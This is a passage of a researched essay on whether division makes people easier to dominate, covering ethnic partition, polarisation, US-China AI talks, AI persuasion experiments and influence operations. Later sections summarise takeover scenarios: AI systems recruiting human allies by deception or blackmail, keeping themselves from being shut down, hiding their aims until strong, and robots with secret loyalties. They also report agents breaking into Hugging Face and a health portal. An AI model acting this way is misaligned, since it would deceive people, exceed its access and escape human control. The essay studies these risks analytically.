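Between 1997 and 2013, split homelands had about 50% more violent political incidents than comparable unsplit ones. Governments discriminated against split groups more often, and ethnic wars were more common among them. Armies from neighbouring countries also intervened in their homelands more often. That last result is the most relevant to the fear of foreign attack, since it links division inside a country to armed force from outside. But the division was a physical border that cut through families and gave each government a minority with relatives next door, which is very different from a disagreement about policy.

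The mistrust and the split homelands were side effects, so they don't fit the definition of divide and conquer very well. Slave traders wanted captives, and the diplomats who drew the borders wanted territory. Colonial governments did sometimes divide their subjects on purpose, but these two studies don't test that.

These cases show why it is risky to infer that a dominated people was easy to dominate because it was divided. In Mexico, there is good evidence that division came first and made conquest easier, because the hostilities predated Cortés and we know who fought on which side. In the African cases, outsiders caused at least part of the division. Both could happen in the same place, since mistrust from one raid could prevent a joint defence against the next, though Nunn and Wantchekon's survey can't show how often that happened.

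### Do states attack neighbours in turmoil?

Conditions have changed since Cortés, but conflicts between modern states are numerous enough to count. Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz (2008) compared pairs of states in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*. They found that countries in civil war are much more likely than others to get into militarised disputes (threats or uses of force) with other states. They then read accounts of the disputes and found that most of the extra ones concerned the civil war itself, such as when a neighbour sends troops to help the rebels or a government chases rebels across a border. They did not find an increase in disputes over unrelated matters, though we would expect one if rivals were simply taking advantage of a distracted country.

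States sometimes take advantage of a neighbor's internal turmoil to attack it. Somalia invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region in 1977, while a revolutionary government was killing its opponents in the capital. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, after Iran's revolution had purged the army. Both attackers gained ground quickly and then lost it. Ethiopia got help from the Soviet Union and Cuba. Saddam Hussein had expected the Arab minority in Iran's oil-producing southwest to welcome his troops, but most did not. By the middle of 1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory, and the war went on for another six years.

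These attacks fit the part of the foreign-attack claim in which a rival sees an opening and takes it. They also show that the rival may judge badly. But both targets had just had a revolution that damaged the army. A country whose citizens are divided over data centres still has its generals and, in America's case, its nuclear weapons.

Turmoil could also make a country more aggressive. In what political scientists call diversionary war, a leader starts a fight abroad to distract people from trouble at home. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis and growing protests. The statistical evidence for diversionary war is much weaker than this example suggests. Brett Ann Leeds and David Davis (1997) studied 18 rich democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found little connection between a government's economic or electoral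 troubles and its willingness to start disputes. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, found that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start a crisis.

One explanation is that other governments may avoid confronting a leader who badly needs a distraction from trouble at home. Domestic trouble could then invite an attack by making a country look weak, but also deter one by making its leader look eager for a fight. The two effects would partly cancel out, so finding no overall relationship would not rule out either one.

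The evidence that turmoil invites attack is fairly good for civil wars, but for revolutions it consists mainly of striking cases. Ordinary political polarisation gives little reason to expect an invasion. It is more likely to weaken a country by making its promises and threats less believable.

### What polarisation does to a country's promises

Schultz argued in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that an opposition party can strengthen its government abroad. Suppose a president threatens to use force. The opposition would like to embarrass him, so if it supports the threat anyway, the foreign rival has reason to think he means it. If it objects, the rival may suspect a bluff. This works only when the opposition decides each case on its merits. If it attacks everything the president does, the rival learns nothing from its objections, and the president loses a way to show he is serious.

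In *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), Schultz described four ways polarisation may hurt the United States. Presidents find it harder to get support from both parties for ambitious or risky policies. The parties can't agree on the lessons of failures. Policy swings further when power changes hands, so other countries doubt that American commitments will last. And foreign governments find it easier to interfere. Schultz argues from history and existing research, and doesn't measure how large these effects are.

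Rachel Myrick's *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) tests more of the argument. Democracies are supposed to benefit in foreign affairs from stable policies, signals that adversaries believe, and reliability as allies. Myrick argues that extreme polarisation erodes all three by making politicians less accountable to the public and to the other party. Her evidence includes comparisons across countries, surveys, experiments, records of politicians' behaviour and interviews with policymakers. In an earlier survey experiment in Britain, people who were reminded of American polarisation viewed the relationship between the two countries less favourably. Such answers don't show that a government would leave an alliance, and such varied evidence doesn't provide a single estimate of how much harm polarisation does.

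In March 2015, for example, while President Obama was still negotiating the nuclear agreement with Iran, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders to warn them that the next president could cancel it. Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for economic relief. Obama did not make the agreement a treaty, which would have needed Republican votes, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

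Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) offer evidence on the other side. They found that non-democracies were more likely to break alliances when a new leader came to power with a different base of support. They found no such effect in democracies, so elections alone didn't make allies unreliable. But their data come mostly from a period when American parties were less polarised than they are now, so Myrick could be right that democracies' old advantage is shrinking.

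All of this makes the commitment problem worse, because an election can undo a promise between states just as a shift in power can.

### The American and Chinese talks on AI

American policy on AI has already changed direction with the presidency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden's officials also met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the talks had no public second round.

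The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI again in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first meeting, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They held it during trade negotiations, and a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman described it as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Their statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and Beijing calls it AI.

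Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's account says that AI must stay under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

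The next round of AI talks was due on 27 November, and no result was widely known by early December. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Both leaders support the dialogue, but the public has seen few details of how it would work.

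Any estimate of how much American divisions contributed to this is an inference. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* give other reasons for the modest results. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks cooperation is difficult because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Both problems would remain even if Americans agreed about AI.

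Reversals between administrations probably still matter. A Chinese negotiator who remembers 2024 and 2025 has reason to discount any American promise that must last beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He meant it warmly, but a commitment on those terms could end when either leader leaves office.

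Some common ground between the United States and China has survived a change of president. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and what Bessent described two years later extends the same idea to other military operations. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chinese state media that the Republicans' midterm losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)), though state media had a strong incentive to present the relationship as healthy.

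Disagreement within the administration is easier to connect to actual delays. The two countries' armed forces have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but differing views among American officials have slowed it down, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Bessent had also criticised the Commerce Department for delays in restricting chip exports. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China threatened to retaliate, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A foreign government might wonder which department speaks for the president, though Bessent insists that they all follow Trump's instructions.

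Washington and the American AI laboratories are also split. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies build some of the most capable systems in the world, each published essays urging more caution in developing it. They and the president were giving Beijing very different advice about how fast to develop AI.

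It isn't clear whether this hurts the dialogue. A warning from people who make money from AI might be more persuasive than one from a government, just as a call to resist in Cason and Mui's experiment was more persuasive when it came from the player the leader had favoured. But DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong where several Chinese experts rejected a slowdown. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with an interest in the outcome. Gong has even less reason to follow Amodei and Altman's advice if their own president rejects it.

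The split could do more practical damage to the incident channel. Triolo points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on a warning it never received. Such incidents have already happened. In 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. A president who opposes regulation may not want to require reporting, and a company that has quarrelled with the government, as Anthropic has, might volunteer less information. Nobody has shown that either has happened, and companies might instead report more to prove that they can be trusted.

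Reporting may be the easiest part to agree on, since Gong too favours mandatory incident reports, like those in civil aviation. It would also survive an election better than a limit on development, because a new president could completely change American AI policy and still want to know when a Chinese system had gone wrong.

The next Congress could change American policy again. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Her party has not adopted that position, but China now has to consider that an American government after 2028 might ask for much stricter limits than this one, or for none. China could respond to this polarisation without attacking, either by waiting or by trying to reach an agreement with Trump while he is willing.

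### Failures that left no record

Most of the evidence in this section comes from recorded attempts to exploit division, and people write more about the successful ones. Kokotajlo considers the objection that he picked his cases to fit his argument. He answers that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence, and he denies that the conquistadors failed many times and succeeded only a few.

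The conquistadors had more failures than Kokotajlo allows. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba sailed from Cuba to Yucatán with about 110 men. Maya fighters killed roughly half of them, and he died of his wounds. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, later took about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four survived. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, the year Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed his plan. These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible, but they matter for estimating how likely the next one is.

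We know about these expeditions because ships left port and people died, but a failed attempt to divide a group can leave no trace. If the Mexica had tried to bribe a Tlaxcalan lord in 1520, and he had refused and kept quiet, no historian would know. Governments also don't announce that they considered attacking a divided rival and decided against it. For both reasons, division probably looks more dangerous in the historical record than it was.

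Another bias works in the opposite direction. A country that is too divided to resist may give in to a demand before any troops move, much as the ruler in Acemoglu and colleagues' model never has to carry out his threats, and a dataset of militarised disputes won't include the case. Rivals also leave a country alone when they judge its quarrels to be superficial and attack when they think its army has collapsed, so the countries they attack differ from the rest in ways that researchers can't fully measure.

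A better test would list the occasions on which a government had a motive to attack a troubled rival, and check what its leaders said in their deliberations about the rival's divisions, whether or not they attacked. This is sometimes possible. For example, historians have studied Saddam Hussein's war with Iran using recordings of his meetings, which American forces captured when they invaded Iraq in 2003. But governments seldom release such records while they are in power. Iraq's became available because Saddam lost, so they are evidence about a ruler whose judgement was unusually bad.

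## How AI systems and their owners could exploit human division

Cortés needed an interpreter and months of talks to win his allies. An AI system can hold a huge number of conversations at once, in almost any language, so it could make dividing people much easier. The people who control AI and foreign governments could both use it this way. AI systems might also do so themselves, if they came to have their own aims.

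### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic instead.

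The researchers recruited experienced human experts and gave the debaters favorable conditions. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another experiment used 19 professional canvassers, whose careers had typically included about 10,000 conversations with the public.

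| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who still lost to the AI after spending eight hours with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have said in their place.

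AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

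In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p and talking to the AI raised it by 21p.

But these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers made a new offer to donate about four and a half months after the original conversations, they found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

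These experiments show that AI can persuade people, but not that it can divide them. Everyone who discussed a proposal heard arguments for the same side, which would tend to bring them together. An airline that wanted to divide its pilots and mechanics would have to tell them different things, such as warning only the mechanics that the pilots were about to settle. In the earlier example of the two unions, the airline prevented a strike by lowering the mechanics' estimate of the pilots' support from 80% to 70%. The AI produced a larger change than that in the experiments, and the airline would need the change to last only until the strike vote. However, Hackenburg and colleagues tested opinions about policy, not expectations about what other people will do, and a mechanic who hears that the pilots are settling can check with a pilot.

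### Would a leader want a divided public?

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader who can pay to shift public opinion. She needs majority support for whatever policy she wants, but doesn't know which policy she will want in the future.

In an example with invented numbers, the leader gains 1 for each year she gets her way. This year 90% of the public support her policy, but next year she is as likely as not to want the opposite, and she would then have to bring support for the current policy down to 50%. Shifting opinion by 20 points costs 1, and the cost rises with the square of the shift, so a 40-point shift costs 4. That is more than the policy is worth to her, so she leaves public opinion alone.

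Now suppose AI cuts the cost of persuasion by nine-tenths. A shift of 40 points then costs 0.4, which is low enough that she would pay it next year if she needed to. There is an even chance that she will, so her expected cost is 0.2. But two small shifts cost less than one big one. If she lowers support to 77% this year, she pays about 0.04 now and has an even chance of paying about 0.18 next year, so her expected cost falls to about 0.13. She therefore starts to undermine support for a policy she currently favours.

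Kunievsky proves that a leader with no rivals never moves opinion away from an even split, and that if persuasion becomes cheaper, she moves opinion at least as far towards an even split as she would have otherwise.

Competition can reverse this. Suppose a rival will hold power next year and want the opposite of whatever the leader wants. The rival would spend at most 1 unit to overturn a majority, which is enough to shift public support by 20 points at the original cost of persuasion. The leader can therefore protect a policy by raising support for it to 70%. If persuasion costs a tenth as much, the same spending can shift support by 63 points, so the rival could overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations, competing leaders may keep the public fairly united while persuasion is expensive, but they push it towards an even split when persuasion is cheap.

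This result is theoretical, and Kunievsky doesn't test it against any real leader's behaviour. Kunievsky also calls a public polarised when it is evenly split, however weakly people hold their views, which is different from the kind of division people usually fear. The leader in the model wants voters she can easily move from one side to the other. In reality, members of hostile camps are hard to move, so a leader who needed this flexibility would have a reason not to create such camps. The model leaves this out because, in it, being committed to a view doesn't make someone harder to persuade.

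### Foreign influence operations

Foreign operators have already used AI to take part in the American dispute over data centres, but with little success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes fake Americans who blamed data centres for high electricity bills. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. The report also describes a second group of accounts, probably run from China, that attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of its posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the group in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads.

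In August 2026 the social media company X announced that it had identified 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese network. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy, according to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026). These posts may be part of the same operation that OpenAI reported in June. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* points out that X's sample posts contained the same illustrations as OpenAI's report. X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need data centres, so X, like OpenAI, has an interest in the subject.

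Foreign state media have joined in openly. *Whose AI?* (Roth, 2026) reports that Alethea, a company that sells advice on online threats, counted around 700 mentions of data centres by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026. That is about four a day for the three countries combined, and only some were aimed at Americans.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta compares the Chinese activity to how Russian trolls exploited existing American arguments over race and policing. American opposition to data centres was already widespread in early 2026, before X or OpenAI had reported any campaign.

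Operations aimed at the November elections mostly failed to find an audience too. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups on X got most of their attention from within their own circles (CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*). Another firm, Cyabra, estimated that one in nine posts about six campaigns for governor or senator showed signs of being fake, but posts by real users still got 99.8% of the views on X (UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*). Cyabra couldn't tell where the fake accounts came from, so some may have been American.

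A Russian operation known as Storm-1516 did much better in October, when it posted two fake videos accusing a Democratic candidate for the Senate. One had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The operators had probably used AI to put other people's faces on actors, but the videos did not reach their audience through AI. The account that first posted them had few followers, and one video spread after three accounts with large followings shared it. The view count also doesn't show whether anyone believed the video, and the accusation had nothing to do with the dispute over AI.

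The main difficulty for people running influence operations is getting attention, and AI has done little to solve it. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that AI had increased the speed and scale of these operations, but the quality of their content stayed low. In the persuasion experiments, the AI had a paid participant's attention for 14 minutes, whereas someone scrolling through X may look at a cartoon about electricity prices for one second.

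These figures probably understate the problem, because researchers are more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people targeted by an operation also have reasons to keep quiet about it. Still, the measured effect is much smaller than people fear.

False accusations of foreign influence can also divide people. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that Kevin O'Leary accused opponents of his Utah data centre of working for China, later said he had "no evidence", and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards argues that tying opponents to a foreign power makes them easier to dismiss. O'Leary made his accusation on national television, so it probably reached far more Americans than the Chinese accounts did.

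### Companies that already have an audience

AI companies can reach people more easily than bot farms can. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. They suggest that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, even if everybody has equal access, because they decide which positions their systems will argue for.

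A company that wanted to divide its critics could give them different advice. Its chatbot might tell an illustrator that suing over her drawings is hopeless and tell an accountant that his work is safe for decades, and neither would know what the other had heard.

There is no public evidence that a company has done this, but at least one chatbot has pushed a political claim after someone changed its instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so odd. They might not notice a chatbot that discouraged lawsuits slightly too much, particularly if it did so only with people who were thinking of suing.

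Competition gives some protection, since a user can ask another company's chatbot. Researchers can also pose as different users and compare the answers they get. Cheap AI persuasion might also help people unite when someone wants to keep them divided. A residents' group that can't afford canvassers could use AI to recruit neighbours, as long as the AI companies allow it.

### AI systems that look for human allies

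Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. His argument depends on their numbers. He estimates that whoever trained the first AI system as capable as a person could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He assumes that the systems want to defeat people and leaves the reasons for discussion elsewhere.

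Karnofsky argues that AI systems could get people to protect their computers from being switched off, the obvious defence against them. A human ally could rent servers and buy land in his own name, so that the authorities saw only an ordinary business. AI systems could recruit allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by telling them honestly that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its friends better. A government might even agree to defend the AI systems' territory. Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed the argument with Karnofsky, has also suggested that AI systems could bargain with rival human factions.

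AI systems wouldn't need a divided public to recruit individuals. If one person in a million accepted an offer to help them, they would have about 8,000 helpers, and humanity would be about as united as before. Police and auditors would be a better defence against this than public unity.

Division matters more if the ally is a government or a large faction. A government that is losing a war might accept help it would refuse in peacetime, just as Tlaxcala's leaders accepted Cortés as an ally against the Mexica. But nobody could hold the AI systems to their promise once they had won, so a government that understood this would turn down any offer whose reward came after the victory. It might still accept immediate help, such as a new weapon, and it might not know that the AI system offering it had plans of its own.

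People also have more reason to unite against AI systems than against other people. Each side in a civil war hopes to be better off if it wins, but almost nobody would be better off if AI systems took over, so most people would want to resist once they saw what was happening. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but he thinks the systems could behave well until they were strong enough to act together, much as rebels hold off attacking until they have a real chance of winning.

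### Divided machines and loyal people

AI systems may also be divided, since two systems with different aims would have reasons to compete. People could use the same tactics against them that rulers have used against people. For example, a company could promise to keep running any system that exposed another's plot. The plotters would then have to trust each other even though each could do better by informing first.

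Karnofsky thinks that AI systems may find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, because developers train them in similar ways. Copies of one system might have the same aims. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together on something the company had not intended. This is weaker evidence of whether systems from rival companies would cooperate, or whether they would do so against humanity. If AI systems fought each other, people might gain time but could also get hurt, as animals do in human wars.

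Some people may side with AI systems without being manipulated or even asked. If a man believes that his AI companion can suffer, he may see a plan to shut it down as cruel and try to stop it. The dispute over AI sentience could then give AI systems human allies.

Something faintly like this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some described GPT-4o as a friend, while others only preferred its writing or had built their work around it. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. No one was defending an AI system against human control, and GPT-4o had not organised the protest, but users' affection for it still made it harder for OpenAI to switch it off.

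There is no public record of an AI system trying to win over a human faction, and every step from here to an alliance against humanity is conjecture. The last step described is the least speculative, because people already form attachments to chatbots and companies profit from them.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

A divider needs to keep people apart only if they could stop him by acting together. The airline wanted to keep its pilots and mechanics apart because their joint strike would ground its planes. If AI systems could fly and repair the planes, a joint strike would get each union 0 instead of 4. Each union would then do better to accept the pay cut, which is worth 3, even if it were certain of the other's support, so the airline wouldn't need to bribe, threaten or mislead anyone.

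Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse their orders. In 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent troops against a group of rebel officers, and hundreds of thousands of people filled the streets to block the troops. Soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, so Marcos lost power and fled the country.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

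- A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use. For example, an army might buy robots that passed its security tests but would obey the manufacturer's chief executive during a coup.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or attack computer networks.

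A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy without having to divide the public. If Marcos had commanded machines that fired on command, the size and unity of the crowd would have had little effect on whether the machines fired.

Automation could help a ruler long before he can do without people altogether. Suppose he has $100 million to spend on buying loyalty. He could offer 100,000 soldiers $1,000 each, or 500 technicians who maintain robot soldiers $200,000 each. The technicians are also easier to watch, and there are fewer of them to have doubts.

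The claim that division makes people easier to dominate applies only while a would-be ruler still needs them as soldiers, officials, taxpayers or voters. Division would do the most harm while people can still stop him from replacing them all with AI. For instance, legislators who can't agree on anything might fail to restrict automated weapons, and by the time the public united, it could be too late.

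How much a would-be ruler tries to divide people is a poor guide to how dangerous he is. A politician who spreads rumours about his opponents still needs something from the public, but someone who expects to command an automated army may have no reason to divide people.

Forethought's scenario concerns future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyberattacks. No ruler can yet run an army without soldiers. A robot army would also need spare parts, electricity and factories, so workers could stop it until AI had automated that work too. Other countries and companies would have their own powerful AI, and some might use it to resist a coup.

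The plotter would also run a serious risk, because he would have to trust his AI systems with the whole operation. He couldn't easily use people to check on them, since the plan is meant to avoid relying on people. If the systems had aims of their own, they could keep the power he had told them to seize. That might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could hand control to AI by mistake.

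One safeguard is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as the soldiers did in Manila, and to have independent experts check them for secret loyalties. Forethought's second scenario shows why an army has to do both before it deploys the robots. If the tests miss a hidden loyalty, nobody will be in a position to object later.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also bring people closer together. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI system called the "Habermas Machine". People in small British groups wrote their opinions on a divisive question. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

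In the 2026 persuasion experiments, 48% of participants who at first opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. An AI that argued for the same policy with everyone could therefore greatly reduce disagreement, at least for a few weeks or months, but it would do so by persuading people to accept whatever position its owner had chosen. The Habermas Machine builds agreement from the participants' own views, which is better when the owner might be the one they need to resist.

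Another experiment directly measured hostility between parties. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used AI to reorder the posts that more than 1,200 Americans saw on X, and published the results in *Science* in 2025. Some volunteers saw fewer posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy, and others saw more. After about a week, feelings towards the other party had shifted by roughly two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among those who saw fewer such posts and colder among those who saw more.

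This is good evidence that AI can reduce affective polarisation slightly and that it can also increase it. The researchers used a browser extension, so they didn't need X's permission. X could make the same change, in either direction, for all its users at once, and few people would know.

A mediator also has to look impartial. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that chatbots were worse at correcting misconceptions when people thought the chatbots were politically biased. If Republicans and Democrats came to use different chatbots, each distrusted by the other party, AI would be much less useful for bringing them together. This is a realistic worry because the two parties' opinions of AI companies are growing further apart.

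None of these studies tested whether people became better at resisting someone who wanted to divide them. Even people who agree with each other need to know that enough others will resist with them.

AI could help with this by collecting conditional promises. Each pilot and mechanic could privately tell a system how many others would have to strike before they did, and the system would call a strike only when enough of them had committed. Nobody would risk striking alone, and the airline couldn't pick out the organisers beforehand. But the system would hold a list of everyone willing to resist and what it would take to stop them, so the unions would have to be very sure the airline could never get it.

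## When a common threat unites people, and when division protects them

In 1987 President Reagan told the United Nations that he sometimes thought about "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. Some people hope that if AI endangers everyone's job or life, Republicans and Democrats will similarly stop fighting each other. Experiments give this hope some support, but they also show that people facing a common threat sometimes blame each other for it.

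### Two groups at a summer camp

The best-known experiment on reconciling hostile groups took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the researchers chose 22 boys, aged about eleven, from similar middle-class families. None of the boys knew each other. The researchers formed two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and at first kept them apart. Then they had the groups compete for prizes that only one could win. The boys were soon insulting each other, burning flags and raiding cabins.

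Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not end the hostility. The researchers had more success with problems that mattered to both groups and that neither could solve alone, such as pulling a truck that wouldn't start. At the end of the competition, about 7% of the friends the boys named were in the other group. After the joint tasks, the figure was 36% among the Rattlers and 23% among the Eagles.

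Sherif and colleagues considered giving the boys a common enemy but decided against it because that would mean conflict on a larger scale. The same objection applies to uniting Americans against China. A broken truck had the advantage of giving the boys no one to fight, and neither group could blame the other for it.

The adults did a lot to create the hostility they were studying. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that the researchers supplied the matches for the flag burning and manipulated scores to increase the rivalry. They let the Eagles win the competition because they feared the team would go home if it lost. Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who pointed out that the camp contained three groups, two of boys and one of researchers. The researchers were dividers in the sense used here, because they could complete their study only if the boys fought.

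An earlier attempt had failed. In 1953 the same team ran a camp in Middle Grove, New York, with groups called the Panthers and the Pythons, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. The boys made friends before the researchers separated them. When the winners of one game congratulated the losers, a senior counsellor called them "soft". Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. But the boys increasingly resented the staff, and one found a notebook confirming a rumour that the adults expected them to fight. Sherif abandoned the study and then suppressed it, according to a review of Perry's book in Australian Book Review.

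We can't tell from one failed camp why it failed. Still, the boys in New York had friends in the other group and a good idea of who was causing the trouble, and both should make people harder to divide.

### Robots, immigrants and blame

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested whether thinking about robot workers makes the differences between people seem smaller. For example, a Christian and a Muslim have different beliefs, but they have more in common with each other than with a robot. Most of the six studies, with 3,312 participants in total, supported the idea.

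In one experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of a different race, religion or sexual orientation, in roles such as their doctor or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. In another experiment, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and handed out bonuses of up to $200. Participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers when all the workers were human, and $1.29 less when some of the workers were robots.

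These results are weaker than they look. After imagining a robot as a son-in-law, a father may rate almost any man more highly without being less prejudiced. The treasurers were giving away imaginary money. In a study that compared people's anxieties, those who were more anxious about robots were less anxious about other human groups, but the researchers had first subtracted each person's average answer from their scores. That subtraction can produce the pattern by itself, because someone whose anxiety about robots is above their own average must be below it on something else. In the fifth study, people who wrote about the growing robot workforce identified with more human groups but were no less prejudiced overall. The average effect across the six studies was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

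*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, reports more worrying results from 12 studies of 31,581 people. In surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who thought automation was worse for workers also had more negative attitudes to immigrants, even after adjusting for their politics and for other worries about work, such as companies sending jobs overseas.

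This correlation doesn't show that fear of automation causes hostility to immigrants, but one of their experiments comes closer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes how participants imagined a company laying people off to cut costs. Some read that the company would restructure its departments, and others that it would bring in technology to do the work. Participants then chose what percentage of each kind of worker to lay off, and those who had read about the technology chose a larger percentage of the immigrants.

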